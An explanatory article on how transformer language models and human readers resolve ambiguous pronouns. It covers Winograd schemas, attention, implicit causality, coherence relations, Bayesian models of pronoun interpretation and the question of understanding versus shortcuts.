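# How transformers resolve ambiguous pronouns, and whether this shows understanding or shortcuts

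## Ambiguous pronouns, transformers and the two explanations

In the sentence "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", readers take "he" to mean George. If the last word is "successful" instead, they take it to mean Paul. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern included a slightly longer version of this pair in their proposed test of machine intelligence. Language models, programs trained to predict words from the surrounding text, now usually give the same two answers as people. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Researchers disagree about how transformers reach these answers. The models may build some representation of one man phoning another who doesn't pick up, or they may rely on regularities in the wording that happen to produce the same answers.

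English grammar doesn't determine which man the pronoun refers to. A pronoun has to agree in gender and number with its antecedent, the earlier expression it refers back to, and Paul and George are both male and singular. A pronoun that fits more than one possible antecedent in this way is ambiguous. Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, made a version that grammar does settle by starting the sentence with "They tried to call George", so that "wasn't" can only go with George and "weren't" can only go with the callers. Word order doesn't settle the original pair either, because the two sentences are identical up to the last word. A rule like "choose the subject" or "choose the nearest name" therefore gets one of them right and the other wrong.

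Knowledge about phone calls settles who the pronoun refers to. Someone who tries to do something may succeed or fail, and someone who receives a call may be free or busy. Yamakoshi and colleagues point out that whether Paul was free to take a call is not at issue, and neither is George's success.

### Interpreting a pronoun and producing one

Pronoun interpretation means deciding whom a given pronoun refers to. Pronoun production means choosing which pronoun to use, or whether to use one at all, for someone already mentioned. It is tempting to treat production as interpretation run backwards, but the two can come apart. Zhan, Levy and Kehler (2020), in *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference*, connect them with Bayes' rule:

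P(referent | pronoun) = P(pronoun | referent) × P(referent) ÷ the sum of the same product over all candidates

P(referent) is the chance that the speaker will mention this person next, in whatever words. P(pronoun | referent) is the chance that the speaker, when mentioning this person, will use a pronoun rather than a name.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a listener hears "John scolded Bill" and expects the next sentence to be about Bill with probability 0.7 and about John with probability 0.3. Suppose speakers use a pronoun 80% of the time when referring to the subject of the last sentence, and 40% of the time when referring to the other person. The next sentence begins with "He". Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for John and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for Bill, so the probability that "he" means John is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46, up from 0.3 before the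 pronoun. In an English experiment that Zhan and colleagues describe, the choice of verb affected whom people expected to hear about next and whom they took "he" to mean, but not how readily they used a pronoun for a given person.

A language model's basic output is the probability of a word, and the word "he" is the same whichever man it refers to. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, point out that in "John infuriated Bill. He ...", the probability of "he" is a single number, so it cannot show which man the model favours. They asked the model questions in words instead. *John praised Mary because he?* (2021) used a man and a woman, and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" after "because". This clearly shows which person the model predicts will be mentioned next, but the pronoun is no longer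 ambiguous.

Many of the studies that look inside models examine production too. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used "they" for a technician in one sentence, then tested whether models would use it again in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The blank clearly refers to the technician, so the model only has to choose the pronoun. In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) had models continue "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with either "her" or "them". Such results are only indirect evidence about interpretation. The parts of a network that choose the right pronoun for a known person may also help to identify the person a given pronoun refers to, but that needs separate evidence.

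### How a transformer processes the sentence

A transformer splits a text into tokens, most of them whole words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. At first each vector encodes little more than the token and its position. The network passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds information to them. By the upper layers, the vector for "he" can hold a good deal of information about the rest of the sentence.

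Attention heads move information between positions. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the computation in *Speech and Language Processing*. The head derives three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, which it uses when that position collects information, and a key and a value, which it uses when other positions collect information from it. To update "he", the head multiplies the query at "he" with the key at each available position, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per position. It divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in the key to keep them small. It then converts them into weights that sum to 1 using softmax, a function that raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total.

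Suppose the keys are four numbers long, only three positions matter, and the raw scores are 4 for "Paul", 2 for "George" and 0 for "call". Dividing the scores by the square root of 4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head adds together 67% of the value at "Paul", 24% of that at "George" and 9% of that at "call", and after one more multiplication the result goes into the vector at "he". The weights measure how much the head takes from each position, but not what information it takes or what later layers do with it.

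A large model has many heads, and training can push them to specialise. GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in all (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). So linking "he" to George may involve dozens of heads in several layers, some of them doing the same job.

The positions a head can draw on also matter. Masked language models, such as BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, learn by filling in a blanked-out word from the words on both sides. Left-to-right models, which include GPT-3 and the chat systems that most people use, learn by predicting the next word and draw only on what came before. In the Paul and George pair, the two sentences are identical until the decisive word, which comes after the pronoun, so a left-to-right model has the same vector at "he" in both sentences at every layer. It can link the pronoun to one man only at "available"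 or later. Jurafsky and Martin discuss a similar case, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", and suggest that the vector at "it" might carry some information about both the chicken and the road at that stage.

Masked and left-to-right models need different experiments. With the masked models, Yamakoshi and colleagues blanked out "he" and compared the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" in the gap. With GPT-4, a left-to-right model, they had to show the whole sentence and then ask a question about it. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

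Researchers often convert word probabilities into surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word. A word with probability 0.25 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with probability 0.125 has 3. If a model gives "she" 0.5 and "he" 0.25 after "John praised Mary because", the surprisals are 1 bit and 2 bits, and the model favours a continuation about Mary. Surprisal is popular because it also predicts how people read. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, analysed six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points and found that reading time rises roughly in a straight line with surprisal. The small GPT-2 model predicted reading times better than GPT-3, even though GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many parameters and is better at predicting text.

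### Situation models and shortcuts

The term "situation model" comes from psychology and means a representation, built while reading, of the people, things and events in a text and how they relate to one another. For the Paul sentence, this representation could be very small, recording only that one man phones and another is supposed to answer. Yamakoshi and colleagues allow that a pronoun test may require no more than this. A world model is a broader internal representation of how things are and behave, which a system uses across many tasks. A system might build a situation model of a phone call without having anything that qualifies as a world model.

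The rival explanation is that transformers use shortcuts, which are rules based on surface cues that give right answers on a test but fail when the cue doesn't match the meaning. A surface cue is a property of the wording, such as position, recency or how often two words appear together, that a system can use without representing the situation. Levesque and colleagues give the example "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast". Text mentions racecars and speed together so often that a program could pick the racecar without working out which vehicle passed which. They advised test writers to replace the racecar with a delivery truck, or to use people's names, because nothing connects the name "Paul" with being successful.

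Names do not rule out every shortcut. A system may have learned from its training text that after "tried to call", the word "available" tends to describe the person called. One such rule looks like a surface cue, but if a system had thousands of them, covering most of the ways people talk about calls, it would be hard to say what knowledge about telephones it lacked. Yamakoshi and colleagues checked for a cruder shortcut, a direct link between the context word and one of the two candidates. They took the context word's vector before any attention had acted on it and checked which candidate's vector it resembled more. This gave the right answers in 15.5% of their 200 sentence pairs, and in only 9 of the 63 pairs that their best masked model solved. That is decent evidence against the racecar kind of shortcut in their materials, but it doesn't rule out a rule that ties "available" to "tried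 to call".

The two explanations predict different behaviour when a word in the sentence changes. If "successful" becomes "available", a system that relies on a situation model should switch from Paul to George, and if "available" becomes "accessible", it should stay with George. A rule based on position or recency gives the same answer throughout. A rule based on word association may switch, depending on the words, so a switch alone excludes only the simplest rules. The results also depend on how switches are counted. Yamakoshi and colleagues' strict score requires the right antecedent to be more probable in both sentences of a pair, while their weak score requires only that the preference shift in the right direction. The largest ALBERT model got 31.5% on the strict score and 81.5% on the weak one. So in half of the pairs, the context word shifted the model's preference in the right direction,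 but not enough to change which antecedent it favoured. A position rule could not produce that shift, though one would hope for more from a reader who had understood the situation.

Paraphrasing the sentence distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. In "George missed a call from Paul because he wasn't available", George is still the unavailable man, but he is now the subject, the first person named and the one further from the pronoun. A transformer that uses a situation model should still choose George, while one that had learned to pick the second name after a verb of calling would now choose Paul.

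The experimenter can also arrange for the usual cue to point to the wrong answer, as in "The school bus zoomed by the racecar because it was going so fast". Speed is more closely associated with racecars, but here the bus is the faster vehicle. Some grammar tests work the same way. Millière describes sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where a system that matches the verb to the nearest noun will wrongly make it singular. Failure on such items is weaker evidence against understanding than it seems, because misleading cues can confuse people too. *Failed examples of Winograd Schemas* includes a sentence about putting a chair in a doorway to keep the dogs out of the kitchen, "but it was too narrow". The chair must be what is too narrow, but readers may struggle to see this because we more often describe doorways that way. Their difficulty doesn't show that they don't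 know what a doorway is. It is more informative to compare how often misleading cues lead people and the model to the wrong answer.

Some ambiguous sentences have no single right answer. Levesque and colleagues rejected "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition" as a test item because Frank could be pleased about either man's victory. A system that represents the situation should have only a weak preference between the two readings, or be able to say that the sentence is unclear. A system that relies on a shortcut such as "choose the subject" would still strongly prefer Frank. But two shortcuts that favor different answers would also produce an even split, so a weak preference alone is weak evidence of understanding.

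A model can both understand and use shortcuts. Trinley and colleagues found that the models they studied link a technician to the pronoun given in the text, but also repeat the most recent pronoun and fall back on stereotypes about occupations. No single mechanism accounted for the models' predictions, but a mixture of the three accounted for 91 to 99.5% of them. The study tested how models produce pronouns, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to rely on only one mechanism when interpreting pronouns.

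Some cues are also hard to classify as either understanding or shortcuts. Implicit causality is the tendency of a verb to make people expect its subject or its object to be named as the cause. After "Amanda amazed Brittany because she", most people write about Amanda, and after "Amanda detested Brittany because she", most write about Brittany. The bias needs hardly any other content. Psychologists have given people sentences like "John praised Tim because he was a dax", with a made-up noun, and asked who the dax was, so that the answer had to depend on the verb. A reader could store this preference for each verb and use it without representing any event. Yet the preference makes sense only because of what amazing and detesting are. Somebody who amazes others has something amazing about them. The preference also depends on whether the continuation gives a cause or a result. In an experiment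 that Zhan and colleagues report, on verbs of the "amaze" type, 84% of continuations that explained the event went on with its subject, against 10% of those that described its result. A fixed entry for each verb would not produce so large a difference. The reader must at least combine the verb with some idea of whether a cause or a consequence is coming.

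## Experiments on how people interpret ambiguous pronouns

People also use surface cues, such as word order, to interpret pronouns. A language model's tendency to link pronouns to the subject of a sentence is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that it hasn't understood the sentence. Psychologists have measured people's preferences since the 1970s, mostly by asking them to finish sentences, timing their reading or tracking where they look.

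### Subjects, first mentions and parallel roles

English speakers tend to interpret an ambiguous pronoun as referring to the person named first in the previous clause, who is usually the clause's grammatical subject. Gernsbacher and Hargreaves (1988) traced part of this to memory. They showed people sentences such as "Tina beat Lisa in the state tennis match", followed by a name, and timed how quickly people could confirm that the name had appeared. People were faster with "Tina" than with "Lisa". They were also faster with the first name when that person had lost the match, and even when she wasn't the subject of the sentence. The task involved no pronouns, though, so the result shows only that the first person named is easier to bring to mind.

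Arnold, Eisenband and colleagues (2000) tracked listeners' eyes to test how they interpret pronouns. Listeners looked at a picture of two cartoon characters while hearing a short story in which Donald brings Mickey some mail, a storm is starting and "he" is carrying an umbrella. When Donald had the umbrella in the picture, listeners were looking mostly at him within a fraction of a second of hearing the pronoun. When Mickey, who was named second, had the umbrella, they were slower to look at him. When Minnie replaced Mickey and the pronoun was "she", listeners looked at her about as quickly as they had looked at Donald, since only she matched the pronoun's gender. Order of mention therefore affected listeners about as early as gender did, before the word "umbrella" could have helped them.

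It is less clear whether people favour subjects as such or match grammatical roles, linking a pronoun that is the object of its clause to the object of the previous clause. In "Ann thanked Kate, and then Tom hugged her", people who favour subjects would take "her" to mean Ann, while people who match roles would take it to mean Kate. Crawley, Stevenson and Kleinman (1990) tested object pronouns like this one and found that people leaned towards the subject. Smyth (1994) objected that the two clauses in such materials often differ in structure. When he matched the structures closely, people linked object pronouns to the previous object, but they fell back on the subject when the match was loose.

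The subject preference also doesn't hold in every language. Hemforth, Konieczny and colleagues (2010) compared matched sentences in several languages. In "The postman met the street sweeper before he went home", English readers mostly took "he" to be the postman, who is the subject. French readers of "Le facteur a rencontré le balayeur avant qu'il rentre à la maison" mostly chose the street sweeper, who is the object. This is probably because French has a very common way to say that the postman went home, "avant de rentrer", which needs no pronoun. A writer who meant the postman would probably have used it, so a full clause with "il" suggests the other man. English has "before going home", but English writers use it less regularly. French readers may reason about what the writer could have written instead, or they may have learned from reading that "avant qu'il" tends to go with the object.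 Either way, the effect of a name's position on interpretation depends on what else speakers of the language could have said.

### Implicit causality

The verb can outweigh the subject preference. Garvey and Caramazza described implicit causality in 1974, and later researchers have measured it for hundreds of English verbs. Ferstl, Garnham and Manouilidou (2011), in *Implicit causality bias in English*, covered 305 verbs by asking 96 people to complete fragments like "John liked Mary because" online. They gave each verb a score:

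bias = 100 × (S − O) ÷ (S + O)

S is the number of completions about the fragment's subject, and O is the number about its object. A verb scores 100 if every completion is about the subject, −100 if every completion is about the object, and 0 if they split evenly. Each fragment named a man and a woman, and *John praised Mary because he?* reports that 94.2% of completions began with "he" or "she", so it was nearly always clear whom people meant.

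In a hypothetical example, 12 people continue "John praised Mary because" with something about John and 48 with something about Mary. The score is 100 × (12 − 48) ÷ 60, or −60. This means 80% of the completions were about Mary, though it is easy to misread as 60%. Adding 100 to the score and dividing by 200 gives the subject's share, here 0.2. The score leaves out completions about both people or neither, so two verbs can have the same score even if one prompts more of these completions.

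Reading times suggest that people think about causes as they read, and not only when a researcher asks them to complete a sentence with one. *A cognitive modeling approach to learning and using reference biases in language* (Toth, Hendriks and colleagues, 2022) describes a Dutch experiment by Koornneef and Van Berkum with sentences that began "David praised Linda because he" or "Linda praised David because he". After "praised", people expect to hear about the person who received the praise. Readers slowed down right after "he" when David was the one praising, even though the pronoun's gender made clear whom it meant. In several eye-tracking studies, listeners started to look at the person the verb made them expect to hear about before they heard the pronoun, and sometimes before they heard "because".

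The verb can also mislead people. *John praised Mary because he?* describes a 1977 experiment in which Caramazza and colleagues showed people one sentence at a time and asked them to say aloud whom the pronoun referred to. In some sentences the stated reason fitted the verb, as in "John criticised Mary because she was so slow", and in others it didn't, as in "John criticised Mary because he was fed up". People took longer when the reason didn't fit the verb, even when the sentence was about a man and a woman and the pronoun alone gave the answer. The delay was larger in those sentences than in sentences about two people of the same gender. An association with the verb slowed people down even though they understood the sentences.

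### How the clauses are connected

One could describe these findings as a list of weighted cues, such as whether a noun is the subject, comes first, has a parallel role, or is the likely cause. Patterson, Schumacher and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Bayesian Approach to German Personal and Demonstrative Pronouns* that every such cue has counterexamples. The list also doesn't explain why a cue is strong in one sentence and useless in another.

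In the 1970s, the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs proposed instead that readers resolve a pronoun in the process of working out how its clause connects to the one before it, rather than searching for an antecedent as a separate step. Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of short texts. In "John impressed Bill. He was a fabulous young man", the second sentence explains why Bill was impressed, so "he" is John. In "John impressed Bill. He decided to hire this fabulous young man", the second sentence gives a result. An impressed person might hire someone, so "he" is Bill. A rule based on position would choose the same person both times, because the opening sentence is the same and "he" is the subject of the second sentence in both texts.

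Linguists call these connections coherence relations. Besides Explanation and Result, they include Elaboration, in which both sentences describe the same event ("Jane went to the bookstore. She took the bus"), and Occasion, in which the second sentence continues the story from where the first ended ("Jane went to the bookstore. She bought a pile of books"). The relation affects whom people write about next. After verbs like "amaze", 61% of elaborations were about the first sentence's subject, a lower share than for explanations but a far higher share than for results.

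Andrew Kehler, a linguist who developed Hobbs's view, argued that some of the cues on the list, such as parallel roles, are by-products of how readers relate events. In "John pushed Bill, and Mary kicked him", the two clauses describe similar events, so the reader matches the pusher with the kicker and the person pushed with the person kicked, which makes "him" Bill. In "John pushed Bill, and Mary told him off", the grammatical roles are the same, but the second clause is more naturally read as a reaction to the first, so "him" is John. If Kehler is right, people have no separate rule about parallel roles, and match the roles as a result of comparing similar events.

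Rohde, Kehler and Elman (2007) gave people openings like "John handed a book to Bill. He" and told some to write what happened next and others to write why the first event had happened. Those writing what happened next took "he" to be Bill more often than those writing why. Cues attached to the words can't easily explain this difference, because both groups read the same words.

Mandarin word order can also be used to separate the effects of wording and coherence. Speakers can move the object in front of the verb with the particle *ba*, roughly "Meihui *ba* Jieyi touched" for "Meihui touched Jieyi". Zhan and colleagues found that people wrote about the subject slightly more often after sentences with *ba*, even though *ba* makes the object more prominent. These sentences had prompted more explanations, which are mostly about the subject after verbs like "touch". When the researchers compared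 explanations with explanations and results with results, the word order made no difference to whom people mentioned.

Mandarin passives presented the person acted on as affected by the event, and people wrote more about results and about that person. In an earlier English experiment, the passive had the opposite effect. After "Linda was amazed by Jane", people mentioned Jane more often than after the active version, perhaps because a writer can leave out "by Jane" and people felt that mentioning her needed justifying. In the Mandarin data, small differences between active and passive remained even among continuations with the same coherence relation, so coherence may not explain the whole effect.

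Hobbs's view is close to the idea that people interpret pronouns by building a situation model. A reader can't see that hiring follows from being impressed without knowing something about both. But words like "because" and "so" mark the relation explicitly, and a system could learn to favour one person after "amazed … because" and the other after "amazed … so" without connecting any events. This is harder to do for examples with no connecting word, and for pairs in which the pronoun refers to different people after the same connecting word.

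### The Bayesian model and its rivals

Coherence explains whom a writer is likely to mention next, but not why the writer would use a pronoun. Kehler and Hannah Rohde accounted for both in the Bayesian formula introduced earlier, which multiplies P(referent), the chance that the writer will mention a particular person next, by P(pronoun | referent), the chance that the writer will use a pronoun if they mention that person.

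The choice of a pronoun can even reverse a reader's expectation. In the earlier invented figures for "John scolded Bill", the next sentence is about John with probability 0.3 and about Bill with probability 0.7, and the writer uses a pronoun 80% of the time for John and 40% of the time for Bill. If the rate for Bill is 30% instead, the probability that "he" is John is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.21), or 0.53. After seeing the pronoun, a reader who expected to hear about Bill should lean very slightly towards John.

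Researchers have tested this model against two simpler ones that each use only one of its two parts. In the Expectancy model, readers take the pronoun to mean whoever they expected to hear about, which gives John a probability of 0.3 in this example. In the Mirror model, readers consider only how often writers use a pronoun for each person, which gives John a probability of 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. The Mirror model quantifies an old assumption in linguistics that speakers use pronouns for the most prominent person and listeners look for that person.

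Experimenters can measure every quantity in the formula. In some trials, people read "John scolded Bill." and write the whole next sentence. Experimenters estimate P(referent) from how often these sentences mention each man first, and P(pronoun | referent) from how often people use a pronoun for him. In other trials, the next sentence already begins with "He", people finish it, and judges decide which man they meant. The three models have to predict the answers from this second kind of trial.

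Kehler and Rohde also made a stronger claim, that the two halves of the formula depend on different things. Meaning, including the verb and the coherence relation, affects whom people mention next, while grammar, chiefly whether the person was the subject, affects whether they use a pronoun. If so, writers should be no more likely to call Bill "he" after "scolded" just because he is the likely topic. This prediction is surprising because one would expect writers to use short forms for people their readers already expect them to mention.

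Zhan and colleagues ran three experiments on Mandarin, with 50, 71 and 87 participants. In the first, participants continued sentences by giving explanations. After verbs that favour the subject, such as "touch" in the emotional sense, 77.7% of continuations were about the subject, compared with 11.7% after verbs that favour the object, such as "fire". In all three experiments, people used pronouns more often for the subject than for the object, and the verb didn't change the size of this difference, much as the strong claim predicts. In two of them, though, people used more pronouns overall after verbs that favour the object, which the researchers could not explain.

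The table gives two measures of fit for each model. The first is R², the share of the variation between items that the model accounts for, so higher is better. The second is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and observed proportions, so lower is better.

| Mandarin experiment | Bayesian | Expectancy | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentences, explanations only | 0.840 / 0.024 | 0.825 / 0.055 | 0.278 / 0.040 |
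| Active and passive | 0.465 / 0.043 | 0.569 / 0.077 | 0.043 / 0.055 |
| Active and *ba* | 0.456 / 0.046 | 0.451 / 0.092 | 0.186 / 0.032 |

The Expectancy model predicts well which items lead people to choose the subject more often, because most of that variation comes from the verb. But it nearly always underestimates how often people choose the subject, so its error is the largest in each experiment. The Mirror model gets the overall rate about right but misses most of the differences between items.

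The Bayesian model avoids both faults, but it doesn't always perform best. In the passive experiment, the Expectancy model had a higher R². In the *ba* experiment, the Mirror model had a smaller error than the Bayesian model and did significantly better on a related measure that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Even in the first experiment, where the Bayesian model had a smaller error than the Mirror model, the difference could have been due to chance. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian model does worse because it multiplies two estimates, both noisy because they come from a limited number of sentences. That is plausible, but they also saw signs that the model underestimates how often people choose the subject, which noise wouldn't obviously explain.

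Patterson and colleagues handled the noise more carefully in a German study by having each model predict a range of likely results instead of a single figure. German also has a second kind of pronoun, which allowed a harder test. *Er* ("he") is fairly flexible in whom it refers to, while *dieser* (literally "this one") usually doesn't refer to the person named first. A model that handles *er* only because the pronoun's interpretation shifts easily might fail on *dieser*.

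Forty-eight people continued sentences in one experiment and 40 in another. Each model's score is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to people's answers in the pronoun trials, which were not used to fit the models. In the first experiment, the Bayesian model scored −728, the Mirror model −860 and the Expectancy model −966. In the second, the scores were −368, −467 and −578. A lead of more than about 4 is normally enough to tell two models apart. There were roughly 1,700 answers in the first experiment, so the models gave a typical answer a probability of about 0.65, 0.60 and 0.57, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. In the second experiment, the Expectancy model's figure was only 0.51. It makes the same prediction for *er* and *dieser*, which people interpret very differently.

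In some conditions, one half of the formula did as well as the whole. The Mirror model matched the Bayesian model on *dieser* after ordinary verbs such as "see" and after verbs like "respect". The Expectancy model matched it on *er* after a group of verbs that put the object first. One test sentence, "Gestern ist dem Feuerwehrmann der Polizist aufgefallen", means roughly that the police officer caught the firefighter's attention yesterday, and the firefighter comes first although the police officer is the subject. In the Bayesian model, whose predictions were consistent with people's answers, the probability that *er* meant the first person named was 0.22 after these verbs and 0.79 after ordinary ones. German readers' preference for the first person named clearly depends on the sentence.

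The German evidence is mixed on the strong claim that information about the verb should matter only to the half of the formula that predicts who is mentioned next. Removing the information from that half lowered the score most, by 55 in the first experiment and 61 in the second. But removing it from the half about pronoun use also lowered the score, by 24 and 35. When the researchers examined each pronoun separately, they found no sign that the verb changed which person writers preferred to use it for. Still, the loss of accuracy suggests that the verb did slightly more than raise the rates of pronoun use for both people in the same proportion, since such a change would cancel out in the formula. Patterson and colleagues add that some recent studies, mainly by Jennifer Arnold and her colleagues, have found limited effects of meaning on pronoun use. The basic formula looks well supported,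 but the clean division between meaning and grammar may be only approximately right.

The formula describes the pattern of people's answers, and it can hold even if nobody multiplies probabilities in their head. It shows how a reader can use both understanding and habit. P(referent) reflects knowledge of what scolding is and what usually follows from it, while P(pronoun | referent) reflects a largely grammatical habit about when to use pronouns. Even a reader who understood the situation perfectly would be right to let the subject preference affect the answer, because writers use pronouns more often for subjects.

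### Learning the preferences from exposure

The difference between French and English shows that people learn at least some of these preferences. Arnold, Strangmann and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of learning among speakers of a single language. They estimated how much people had read by asking them to pick out real authors from a list of names, a standard test on which heavy readers do better. People with higher scores more often took an ambiguous pronoun to refer to the subject of the previous sentence. This is a correlation, and heavy readers may differ from others in other ways. Still, if the subject preference were a crude fallback for people who don't read carefully, practised readers would probably show it less.

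Toth and colleagues describe two studies by Guan and Arnold that tested whether ordinary language contains the implicit causality pattern that people would need to learn. The first searched the web for phrases like "he amazed me because", collected 548 examples and checked whom the next clause mentioned. The clause mentioned the subject again in 87% of the examples with verbs that favour the subject, against 45% with verbs that favour the object. It mentioned the object again in 90% of the examples with verbs that favour the object, against 53% with verbs that favour the subject. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a clause can mention both people.) The second study searched telephone conversations without requiring the word "because", and found no such pattern. It was a weak test, because only about a tenth of the examples contained an explanation and most of the people or things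 mentioned were inanimate. A learner who tracked only verbs would find little pattern in speech like this, but would find a strong one by also noticing when an explanation was coming.

Toth and colleagues then built a computer simulation to test whether general-purpose learning would be enough. It processed short texts, predicted whom the next sentence would mention and in what form, and adjusted itself according to how the texts continued. It learned to predict the subject after some verbs and the object after others. It also learned to predict pronouns for subjects and names for objects, which is the habit behind the other half of the Bayesian formula. Both preferences carried over when the researchers introduced new people or a new verb. But the researchers had written these imbalances into the texts. Their results show that a learner with no special machinery for pronouns can acquire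 such preferences from suitable input, but leave open whether children do it this way.

If people acquire these preferences partly by tracking what tends to follow what, then learning them from statistics doesn't by itself show that a language model lacks understanding. The statistics also reflect how people behave. Toth and colleagues note that people who apologise have usually done something that calls for an apology, and people who are congratulated have usually done something to earn it. Writers describe such events, so the pattern appears in text, and a learner who picks it up learns something true about apologies.

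Models trained on text may show the same preference as people, but people know more about apologies. They have apologised and been forgiven, and they can check the pattern in the text against their own lives.

### Recordings from the human hippocampus

Behavioural experiments record people's choices and how long they take, but not what happens inside the brain when someone reads "he". Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Some of the electrodes reached the hippocampus, a region important for memory. It contains concept cells, each of which responds to one particular person or thing in any form. A cell for the cartoon ogre Shrek fires when the patient sees his picture and when the patient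 reads or hears his name.

*Concept cells and pronouns* (Dolan, 2024) describes a two-stage experiment. The researchers first showed 22 patients pictures of celebrities, friends and relatives to find cells that responded to one of them. The patients then read pairs of sentences about those people, such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant. He ordered a drink", and answered a question that checked who they thought the pronoun meant. According to the published data files, the researchers recorded from 392 fine wires over 49 sessions, and 307 units (single neurons or small groups of them) responded strongly enough to include.

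Cells that had responded to a name became active again at a pronoun that referred to the same person. For example, the Shrek cell fired at "Shrek" and again at "he". The strength of the response to the pronoun predicted whether the patient would answer the question correctly. The recordings can't show that the cells produce the answer, because the researchers did not switch the cells on or off to test their effect.

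In most of the sentences, gender settled who the pronoun referred to. The researchers also included some ambiguous ones, such as "Donald Trump and Shrek walked into a bar. He sat at the table", and asked patients which of the two they had pictured sitting down. When a patient later chose Shrek, the Shrek cell had typically responded more strongly to the name "Shrek", before the patient reached "he". This looks more like the advantage in memory that Gernsbacher and Hargreaves measured than like reasoning about the scene. Either character could sit at a table, so the scene gives no basis for choosing between them.

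The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a pronoun reactivates the representation of its antecedent. It didn't test how the brain uses knowledge to choose between two candidates, as readers must with Paul and George. Dolan suggests that future recordings could use sentences like "The teacher told the student that he would need to study harder."

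## Benchmark tests with Winograd schemas

Artificial intelligence researchers use sentences called Winograd schemas, in which a reader needs knowledge to decide which of two candidates a pronoun refers to. The name comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis on programming computers to understand English. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" refers to the demonstrators. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of such pairs, as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The Paul and George sentences are also Winograd schemas.

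Programs' scores on Winograd schemas rose from chance level to nearly human in about two years. Researchers still disagree about what that success means, partly because they count right answers differently.

### How a schema works

The two sentences of a schema differ in only a word or two, and each contains two noun phrases and a pronoun. Changing those words must change what the pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) lists further conditions that rule out easy solutions. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", paired with the same sentence ending in "carcinogenic", breaks the rules because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. A sentence about a racecar going fast breaks them too, because "racecar" and "fast" are associated. Both sentences should also read so naturally that a reader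 might not notice the pronoun could refer to either noun phrase.

Levesque's argument that word statistics won't solve the schemas depends on the pairing. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and asks a question about it. One sentence reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", and the question is what is too large. The other sentence in the pair has "small" in place of "large". As with Paul and George, a rule based on word order gets one sentence right and the other wrong, so a program that relies on it will average 50%. The only other clue is the changed word, but both "large" and "small" go well enough with trophies and with suitcases. Levesque and colleagues called such items "Google-proof", because searching a huge collection of text for words that occur together would not help much.

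The argument holds for counts of single words and word pairs but is weaker for longer patterns, such as a link between "tried to call" and "available", or between "doesn't fit in" and "too large". Kocijan and colleagues, including two who developed the test with Levesque, now accept that counting search results was much too simple a measure of what statistics can do.

Good schemas are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three an hour. One promising attempt was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]", but "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase that word association could give away the answer. The standard set has only 273 sentences.

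One reason for the difficulty is that people don't always choose the most sensible reading. Kocijan and colleagues cite examples that Andrew Kehler published in 2015. One puts Winograd's sentence in the passive: "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council because they feared violence". Readers generally take "they" to be the demonstrators, although the same background knowledge about councils, permits and violence applies. Another is "Margaret Thatcher admires Hillary Clinton, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". Readers take "her" to be Clinton, even though Thatcher was a far more likely object of Bush's worship.

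These examples show a problem with using the schemas to test common sense. Test writers have to discard sentences whose wording conflicts with the sensible reading, so the finished test includes only sentences where the two are compatible. A program with plenty of common sense and no feel for English could do well on it and still misread the passive sentence by human standards.

### From guessing to 90%

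Some researchers expected the test to fail. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, warned Davis by email that the test would lead to clever brute-force techniques but no understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built one of the first systems to do much better than chance.

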